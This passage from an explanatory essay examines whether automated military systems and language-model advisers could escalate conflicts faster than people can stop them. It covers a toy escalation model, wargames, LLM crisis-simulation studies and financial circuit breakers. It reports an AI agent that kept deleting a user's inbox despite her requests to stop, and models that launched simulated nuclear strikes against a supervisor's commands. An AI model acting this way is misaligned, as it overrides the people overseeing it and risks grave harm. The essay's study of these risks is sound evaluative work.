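So the flash crash is weak evidence that a war would grow as quickly as prices fell, or end as harmlessly. It is much better evidence that sensible rules can combine to produce a result nobody wants. The seller limited itself to a fixed share of trading. High-frequency traders refused to hold more than they could afford to lose. Other firms bought where the price was low and sold where it was high, and savers arranged to sell before their losses grew. Any of these rules would have passed a test on its own, but together they led to some shares selling for a penny. In *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a much wider survey of how people and machines interact, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues similarly conclude that studying either one alone is not enough to predict what they will do together.

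This can happen without a common venue, a referee or money. Suppose that in the prime minister's strait, one navy's software sends a surveillance drone towards any radar that switches on, to identify it. The other navy's software switches on another radar whenever a drone approaches, to track it. The drones and active radars multiply, and within minutes both coasts look as if they are preparing to attack. Neither navy could find the fault by testing its own software, because the fault arises only when the two programs interact, and each navy keeps its program secret.

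## Could fighting between automated forces outrun the people in charge?

The drones and radars in the strait multiply because each navy's software responds to every move with another. Missile launches could multiply in the same way, and the simple model below illustrates when people would be too late to stop them. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a forecast.

### How an exchange grows

Suppose each response is *r* times as large as the strike it answers, and responses come every *t* seconds. People need *T* seconds to notice what is happening, decide what to do and get an order through. In that time the two sides make *T*/*t* responses, so the latest one is *r*^(*T*/*t*) times the size of the first strike.

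If *r* = 1.05 and *T* = 300 seconds, a ten-second gap between responses allows 30 of them. Since 1.05^30 is about 4.3, an exchange that began with 10 missiles grows to a single volley of 43. A one-second gap allows 300 responses, and 1.05^300 is about 2.3 million. The volley would then be 23 million missiles, more than any arsenal could supply.

The stock of weapons also matters. If each navy has 500 missiles, both will have fired nearly all of them after about 35 responses, whatever the pace. With ten-second responses, this takes almost six minutes, so a stop order that arrives after five minutes saves nearly 300 missiles. With one-second responses, the magazines are nearly empty after 35 seconds, and the same order arrives more than four minutes too late.

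If *r* is 0.95, the exchange dies out, and faster machines make it die out sooner. With ten-second responses, the strike at five minutes is about a fifth the size of the first. The exchange can still do a lot of harm, because all the strikes together can add up to 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times the first one, so a first strike of ten missiles would lead to about 200 in total.

Two systems ordered to respond in kind will produce an *r* of 1.05, without anyone choosing it, if each overestimates the last attack it suffered by 5%. The number can also be much higher, such as 2 if every missile draws one in return from each of two ships.

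| Size of each response (*r*) | Time between responses | Latest response after five minutes, compared with the first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 seconds | 0.2 times |
| 1.05 | 10 seconds | 4.3 times |
| 1.05 | 1 second | 2.3 million times, if the weapons lasted |
| 2 | 60 seconds | 32 times |

With an aggressive enough rule, then, an exchange with a whole minute between responses can grow more than one with ten seconds between them.

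Fighting between automated forces need not be very fast to outrun the people in charge. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe two booksellers whose pricing programs responded to each other on Amazon until, in April 2011, an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. This took weeks, and either seller could have stopped it on any day by checking the price. But even someone who is watching may be unable to stop an automated system. CNAS (2026) mentions a Meta safety researcher whose AI agent rapidly deleted her inbox and kept going despite her requests to stop.

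In a real fight *r* would change, because a strike that destroys launchers weakens the reply, while one that kills people may strengthen it. The Forge describes wargames and surveys in which the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that officers retaliated less aggressively for losing a drone than for losing a crewed aircraft. As long as people choose the reply and only machines are lost, *r* may well be below 1.

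The Forge argues that mild responses to attacks on drones also tempt governments to take more risks. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. The Russian commanders probably expected no severe response because no American life was at risk. So drones may give governments more reason to start an exchange while making each one less likely to escalate.

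### Where responses come quickly

Cyber operations and jamming, in which one program attacks and another defends, have some of the shortest cycles. A defender who waited for a person to approve each countermeasure would be too late. A 2020 analysis for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, classes both as machine-speed, along with ships' missile defences and the systems that shoot down rockets fired at tanks. Using a scheme from the American research institute RAND, it classes planning tools, decoys, drones that circle in search of a target, and large drone swarms as slow enough for people to take part.

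Altmann and Sauer, by contrast, expect swarms to be very fast. If two swarms are close together in a crisis, each one's software will have a split second to respond to signs of an attack, by dodging or firing before the swarm is destroyed. The disagreement is mostly about distance. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour reaches another drone 100 metres away in about four seconds, but needs half an hour to cross a strait 50 kilometres wide.

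A missile travelling just below the speed of sound would take nearly three minutes to cross the strait. If each navy waits until it is hit before it answers, there is time for only one response in five minutes. But if each navy's software fires as soon as it detects a launch, the width of the strait hardly slows the exchange.

A purely defensive system tends to end an exchange, because shooting down an incoming missile does not by itself give the other side anything to respond to. Altmann and Sauer point out that some automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire as well. Those systems can keep an exchange going.

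Ammunition also runs out, and most warships have to return to port to reload their larger missiles, so a second exchange on the same scale might be days away. Distance and ammunition do little to slow software, which costs nothing to copy. But an attacker usually needs weeks or months to get into a well-defended network before a program can do its damage in seconds. A government that has not done this work beforehand can do little to respond with a cyber-attack of its own.

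### Why firing first can matter more than firing fast

The model begins with a strike and does not include the reasons for ordering it. A government might order one because it fears what will happen if the enemy fires first. That fear can start a war even when both governments have hours to think.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, complains that writers often mention pre-emption without coherently explaining how it leads to war. Both sides suffer losses in a war, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* answers that no such settlement exists once the advantage of striking first outweighs those losses.

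Suppose the strait is worth 100 points to whoever controls it, and each side would lose 20 by fighting a war. If firing first brings no advantage, each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 points to each. Both would do better with any settlement that gives each more than 30. If the side that fires first wins 60% of the time, attacking is worth 40, and an equal split still suits both. At 75%, attacking is worth 55. Two governments cannot both get 55 out of 100, so whatever they agree, at least one would gain by attacking. This is true whenever the side that fires first wins more than 70% of the time, and the calculation does not depend on how fast anyone reacts.

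Speed matters here mainly because it can change the advantage of firing first. Altmann and Sauer think swarms would increase that advantage. A swarm can attack from many directions at once, is hard to stop, can be cheap, and puts none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. Small drones could damage antennas and sensors, or kill the leaders who would order a reply. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, a report on a wargame about uncrewed ships and aircraft in the South China Sea, notes that naval history and Chinese doctrine both emphasise the decisive advantage of striking first.

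Fast defences reduce the advantage of striking first, and so does a force that can keep fighting after losing some of its units. Leys discusses this idea for swarms as "first-blow absorption". A commander with 500 drones can lose 20 and still take an hour to find out whether the attack was a mistake.

The law may not restrain governments much either. Under the standard Leys uses, a state may act in anticipatory self-defence if the threat leaves "no moment for deliberation", and a great many threats would meet that standard at machine speed.

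The same fear can make a war worse once it has begun. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, describes a scenario around 2030 in which NATO uses swarms to suppress Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, as part of a campaign to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so its leaders might conclude that NATO was coming for their nuclear weapons and use some while they still could. The speed of NATO's weapons could frighten them into that decision even if they took their time and consulted advisers.

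### RAND's wargame

RAND looked for such effects in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report it calls exploratory. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, gives the question behind the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020): "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?"

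In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyber-attack then cut one of China's aircraft carriers off from Laoshi, a central AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but this mattered little because the carrier was old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched.

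Next, on the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard.

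Those were the first deaths in the game. Wong and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but she recalls that "it was a different game after that". China launched a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus, killing people and damaging ships. The allies withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

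RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the moves are better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. China's AI chose a blockade that its opponents could not interpret, and China may have thought that sinking an empty cargo ship carried little risk. Allied players who had lost patience chose to sink a crewed submarine, and no rule forced them to reply automatically. People also played the game at their own pace, so they could only assume what machine speed would do. The evidence comes from a single game with one set of players.

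Japan and the United States mostly let people make decisions and sent machines into danger, a combination that RAND considers less likely to lead to escalation. China left many decisions to machines but had people crew its ships and submarines, which made its moves harder to predict and its losses harder to bear. However, the allies' more cautious approach left them reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict would escalate. A government that keeps people in charge may have to accept that disadvantage.

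Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, somewhat like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. This works only if the other side sees it. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomy may be little more than a checkbox on a screen and that an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one. An enemy might therefore miss the threat.

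A pause might go unnoticed, or it might intensify the fighting. Laird suggests that a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond to a pause by attacking harder. In the model, one side's restraint would then raise the other side's *r*.

Other games have produced calmer results. *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes crisis simulations run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The simulations varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI, with no observable effect on strategy. Players still tried to combine diplomatic, economic and military measures. This suggests that leaders do not panic merely because a rival has AI. But the trial tested people's choices, so it could not show what happens once two automated systems are firing at each other.

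### Would armed forces let this happen?

Altmann and Sauer think competition will push militaries to let weapons attack without a human decision. Removing the person saves the seconds needed for a radio link and a human decision, and a force that accepts that delay may lose to one that doesn't. They quote Robert Work of the Pentagon, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

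They also compare swarms with the nuclear warning systems of the Cold War, which several times reported attacks that were not happening. One false alarm came from sunlight reflected off clouds, and another from a training tape that somebody had fed into the system. People had time to find the mistakes because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Software controlling a swarm might mistake a glint of sun for a rocket flame, and people might not have time to catch the error because the opposing swarm could be four seconds away.

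Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the most famous of these false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet warning system showed American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the warning system. He also thinks the speed of conventional war could affect nuclear forces indirectly, because leaders who fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision may give commanders permission to launch in advance, or plan to launch on warning alone.

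But Horowitz gives the opposite case at equal length, first questioning why an armed force would build such a system. Commanders want weapons that work, and the difficulty of testing AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options. Fast software could even slow a crisis down, because a system that recognises a launch a minute earlier gives people another minute to check it. And nuclear states already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily make deterrence fail.

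Horowitz expects the greatest danger soon after a new system arrives, when people trust it more than it deserves. In 2003 American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft because their crews had too much confidence in the system's identification of friend and foe. After accidents like that, people may trust even an improved system too little until they learn from experience what it can do. He also thinks that governments will take fewer risks with AI if they are sure their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to take those risks.

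His argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for cheap drones, because drone commanders have more reason to put readiness ahead of caution. Governments can also override cautious officers, and President Trump's order of June 2026 is an attempt to hurry them. Altmann and Sauer, who belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of military robots, base their argument on a fairly unusual situation in which two armed swarms face each other at close range with permission to fire. Commanders could often avoid this by keeping the swarms apart. Altmann and Sauer also accept that there is no such danger when only one side has these weapons.

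Horowitz says the evidence to settle the question does not exist yet, particularly for nuclear forces. The autonomous attacks reported from Ukraine do not provide it, because the drones near Bakhmut and over Zaporizhzhia attacked people and objects on the ground. They did not involve two automated forces responding to each other.

### Do wars start by accident?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey denies that fighting ever outruns the people in charge. "No wars are unintended or 'accidental'", he wrote in *The Causes of War*. According to *The Paradoxes of War*, The Sydney Institute's review of his work, the leaders of 1914 acted knowingly but underestimated how much the outcome depended on chance.

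Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, apply Blainey's view to Taiwan. They argue that some American efforts to avoid provoking China could make Xi Jinping more optimistic about a war. If they are right, safeguards against accidental war could encourage a deliberate one. For example, a navy that slows down its weapons to avoid starting a war by mistake might look like an easier target to someone considering an attack.

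Pre-emptive wars, which a state starts because it expects an attack very soon, are rare. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the American political scientist Dan Reiter, found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Fear of being struck first is common in crises, so something must have held governments back in nearly all of them. The harm and expense of war are part of the reason, since Game Theory 101 finds that the advantage of striking first is rarely large enough to outweigh them.

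All these wars began at human speed, when a leader who feared an attack could usually wait another day to see whether it came. This weakens Blainey's and Reiter's evidence, but it isn't evidence for the opposing view.

Blainey's claim is also narrower than it sounds, because he accepts that leaders often do not intend a war's length or bloodshed. Two navies that fired 1,000 missiles in 35 seconds might finish before either government had decided whether it was at war. If the governments then made peace, there would be no war for Blainey to explain, and if they fought on, they would have chosen to. His claim would hold in both cases, even though the ships had been sunk before either government made that choice.

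Reiter's count of pre-emptive wars depends on how often firing first brings a real advantage. In June 1967 the advantage was enormous, because Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Few governments between 1816 and 1980 had an opportunity like that, which probably helps to explain why so few started pre-emptive wars. If swarms made such opportunities common, pre-emptive wars could become common too, even among governments with plenty of time to decide.

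## Do AI models escalate when they play national leaders?

People started all 67 wars in Reiter's count, so those wars reveal little about what software would do in a leader's place. Researchers have studied this by having language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, play presidents and ministers in simulated crises. The models often escalate, but how far they go depends heavily on the rules and wording of the game. Few of the experiments check whether escalating served the goal in the model's instructions.

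### How the experiments work

Much of this work starts from a game that Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) designed for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) explains how the game works. One language model plays eight invented countries, each with its own history and objectives, for 14 simulated days. Every day the program describes the world from each country's perspective, and the model picks that country's moves from 27 permitted actions, which range from negotiation to nuclear attack. A language model then summarizes the consequences, and the next day starts from that summary.

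Each action has a fixed score, from −2 for opening peace talks or disarming to 60 for a nuclear attack. Opening peace talks 30 times would cancel out one nuclear attack, so an average score can hide one. Other studies count escalation differently, so the word can mean very different things from one study to another. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, counts both harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation.

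Rivera and colleagues tested five models: Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base. All five escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers, was the worst. These models are now old, so newer studies are a better guide.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, made the most headlines of the newer studies. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

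On every turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides act simultaneously. They choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne scores the actions from −95 to 1,000 but gives the models only descriptions. Once a side acts at the nuclear level, there is a 5 to 15% chance that an accident makes its action more violent, and the opponent cannot tell that it was an accident.

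| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450, a tactical nuclear strike, or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850, a nuclear threat against cities, or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000, all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. But two of the actions above 450 are threats, so a side that threatened cities without firing anything could count as having used nuclear weapons. The two all-out wars under GPT-5.2 were accidents, since it had chosen 950 and 725 and the program raised both to 1,000. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight actions involving a concession or withdrawal.

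It is harder to say whether the models kept to their aims, because the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities earned little territory until one side had used tactical nuclear weapons. In one scenario, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The strike served its objective in the game, but few governments would launch one to gain mining rights.

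Another scenario warned that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4 of one such game. Claude opened another game of the same scenario, which it won, by returning its forces to their starting positions, so the warning did not make an attack inevitable. Claude said that the intelligence it had was only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it feared.

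A low score can also be a sign of failure. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. When it played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in every game and won six of eight. A government that tested it only in open-ended crises would have learned little about how it behaves when time is short.

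Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories, because the stories with deadlines also had higher stakes. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives cleaner evidence from a much simpler game, in which players repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing. Telling players when the game would end made war more likely. Adding a third player raised the chance of war by 16.3 percentage points.

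The New York Post reported that AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) accepts the headline as accurate. Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot support that comparison.

### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern a crisis that might escalate. In these, a model advises a named nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and sometimes added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. They put every version to each of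 eight models five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

On the escalation questions, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never did.

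These rates look far lower than Payne's, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one. The rest probably comes from the rules, since Payne's players faced an opponent who was also escalating, and they gained territory by escalating further.

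The benchmark's most troubling result for a government is that models often gave inconsistent advice. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of prompts, the same model's answers were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. A minister who asks only once therefore cannot tell whether she has received the model's usual advice.

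The models' answers also varied with the state they advised. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some rely on threatening early use. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The added sentences had less effect, raising the nuclear rate significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

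The benchmark had no correct answers to grade against and no human answers for comparison. It therefore shows which options models tend to pick, but not whether those options would achieve a government's goals.

### How much instructions can change

If wording and settings affect escalation this much, users may be able to reduce it by changing them. Elbaum and Panter tried this with Rivera's game and Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model with little safety training. They used only the version in which no attack has yet taken place, and ran each variant ten times. One change was to the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800.

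| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for a private plan that weighs objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for private thoughts on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write about de-escalation before acting helped a lot more than giving it facts about escalation, which had little effect. The writing instruction also ended nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Lower temperature probably helps because violent actions are often unlikely choices that come up by chance, so it would not help with a model whose most likely choice was violent.

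Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a tendency to escalate is not fixed, at least in this model. But, as they acknowledge, they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a country that gave way on everything would have scored very well.

Instructions can also push a model towards violence. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were launched after the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

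League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, more than a model's disposition, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. Still, Red's objective, as they describe it, did not include keeping its own cities intact.

A model that disobeys a clear order is a different problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 models, including GPT-4o and o1, launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. No change to the scoring could account for this disobedience. The simulations used models that are no longer current, but disobedience is the result most worth testing again on new ones.

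### Experts in the same game

To judge whether a model escalates too much, researchers need to know what people would do with the same information. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. In the game, an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faces many small Chinese militia vessels. Players recommend a response and set the rules for using a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and players must respond to China's reaction. The two moves offer 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each set-up. In each game, the model wrote a discussion among six imagined players before choosing its actions.

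GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Of the human teams that tried to calm the crisis on the first move, 65% still chose aggressive actions on the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o.

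This study comes closest to testing a political aim, because the president gives the players three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues ran the simulated games with and without these priorities. When given the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often and used the weapon's fully automatic mode more. The only change in GPT-4 and GPT-4o was that they became less likely to hold fire.

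So an order that included avoiding escalation made GPT-3.5 more aggressive. It may have followed the ranking and put sailors' lives first, but shooting at the boats could start a battle that kills those sailors. The game cannot show whether it would, because choices on the first move do not affect what happens on the second.

The models were also poor at playing particular people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's decisions. A staff that used one of these models to imitate an enemy leader might have got the model's usual behaviour instead.

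Newer models' choices also become less like those of humans as a crisis continues. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in American MBA programmes. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33% in the second. Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round, which suggests that the scenarios encouraged escalation. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, so a minister could not judge a recommendation's severity from its tone.

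### From a simulated leader to a planning tool

The models' choices depend on the wording of the prompt, which weakens any claim that a particular model is hawkish or dovish. In an informal test reported in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked whether a leader should destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of the leader's own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 on the other side. Playing the United States, Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs. Playing China, it never struck the United States in 12 runs, although only the country names had changed. The samples are small, but a difference of 10 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the Greenland game of *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, adding norms to the prompt strongly reduced escalation.

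This sensitivity is a problem for the experiments and for anyone who relies on the models, because a tired staff officer will not test twelve versions of a question before sending it.

Fixed lists of actions may distort the results less than critics fear. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives that models proposed mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. But conditions matter, because an offer to stop if the other side stops can end a crisis.

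Matlin (2026) points out in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that when a language model acts as referee, it determines both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. If the referee describes a patrol as a provocation, the other players will respond to it as one. Researchers could then blame the leaders for escalation that the referee introduced.

Nobody dies in a simulation, which may make any player reckless. Comparing models with human experts in the same game only partly controls for this. Payne suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, which a real president would feel. A model would have nothing to lose in a real war either, so the lack of stakes makes the game less realistic for the human players but not for the models.

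Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' escalation on their training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. If they are right, the same bias could appear in a military tool built on one of these models. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes other, less alarming AI-run games, in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

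The largest difference between these tests and likely real use is that the models play a president rather than help one. Scale AI helped to build NDM Bench but opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions (*Introducing NDM Bench*, 2026). A planning tool would more likely draft options for a staff to compare, and would influence decisions largely through the options it left out. It would also have its own instructions, documents and software, so it might behave better or worse than the bare model.

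These games also provide little evidence about machine speed, because the models take turns, like the players in RAND's wargame, and the program waits until every side has moved. The results are much more relevant to the advice a government might get than to whether two automated defences would keep firing at each other.

### A more telling test

A better experiment would give the model an aim with limits and measure success separately from escalation. Suppose the model advises the prime minister, who wants 40 missile launchers withdrawn from the island by agreement, without a war. Each game would record whether the garrison left and how much force the navy used. A model that bombed the harbour and one that let the other side close the strait would both fail, although their escalation scores would be far apart.

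The aim should then change during the game. If the prime minister accepts a ceasefire on the fifth turn, the testers can count how many more strikes the model recommends. In other runs, the enemy could hold fire for two days, and the testers could check whether the model reports the pause and treats it as a possible signal.

To find out what causes escalation, the testers would change one thing at a time, such as the deadline, the country names or the list of actions, and run each version hundreds of times. If a model escalates in half of 20 games, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 400 games, it is about 5. Running that many games is possible with software but not with human teams.

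Experts should play the same role with the same information, some alone and some with the model's advice, because a planning tool would advise people. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for studying such tools through experimental wargames. It cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

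The final runs should use the system a navy intends to field, with its real instructions and documents, and the navy should repeat the runs after every update. Fitoussi found a difference between countries in Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Opus 5.5, though all three models come from the same company.

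## Would a circuit breaker work in a war?

Some dangerous interactions between a navy's software and the enemy's will appear only when their ships face each other, however often the navy tests its software. A circuit breaker, which is a rule that automatically pauses or limits activity when a measured quantity passes a set level, might reduce the damage. American financial exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988, and several writers want armed forces to copy them.

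### How exchanges halt trading

American exchanges measure how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes these rules. It is the exchanges' own review, and large trading firms helped to prepare it.

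The exchanges adopted the first circuit breaker after Black Monday in October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in a day. By 1997 the limits were set in points on the Dow. On 27 October that year, a fall of 350 points, or 4.54%, stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the fall had reached the next limit, 550 points, and the market closed early (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2017). The exchanges later changed to percentages and set the limits much wider.

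Other countries have chosen different levels. The Korean levels below come from Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

| Market | Short halts | Closed for the day |
|---|---|---|
| United States, now | 15 minutes at 7%, and again at 13% | 20% |
| South Korea, now | 20 minutes at 8%, and again at 15% | 20% |
| China, January 2016 | 15 minutes at 5% | 7% |

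A rule based on the whole market doesn't protect a single share that collapses by itself, as some did in May 2010. American regulators have since added price bands for individual shares, under the "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan. For large companies, computers block trades more than 5% above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most other companies, the limit is 10%. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, they can trade only between $95 and $105. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so it limits how fast a price falls more than how far.

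Some safeguards restrict trading without stopping it. Under an order approved in August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), two American exchanges will start trading overnight on 6 December 2026 with a fixed 20% price band and no automatic pause. Orders to trade outside the band will fail, but trading within it will continue. South Korea's "sidecar" rule temporarily restricts trading by programs but leaves people free to trade. A military equivalent would switch off automatic attacks but let crews fire by hand. On 28 July 2026 the Korean exchange used sidecars soon after the market opened, but the main index kept falling and reached the 8% limit that morning.

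### Four halts in March 2020, and four days in China

As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 hit the 7% limit that halts trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On 16 March it did so one second after the market opened. The exchanges reported that all of the more than 9,000 shares stopped trading on time. Every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the index never reached the 13% limit. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

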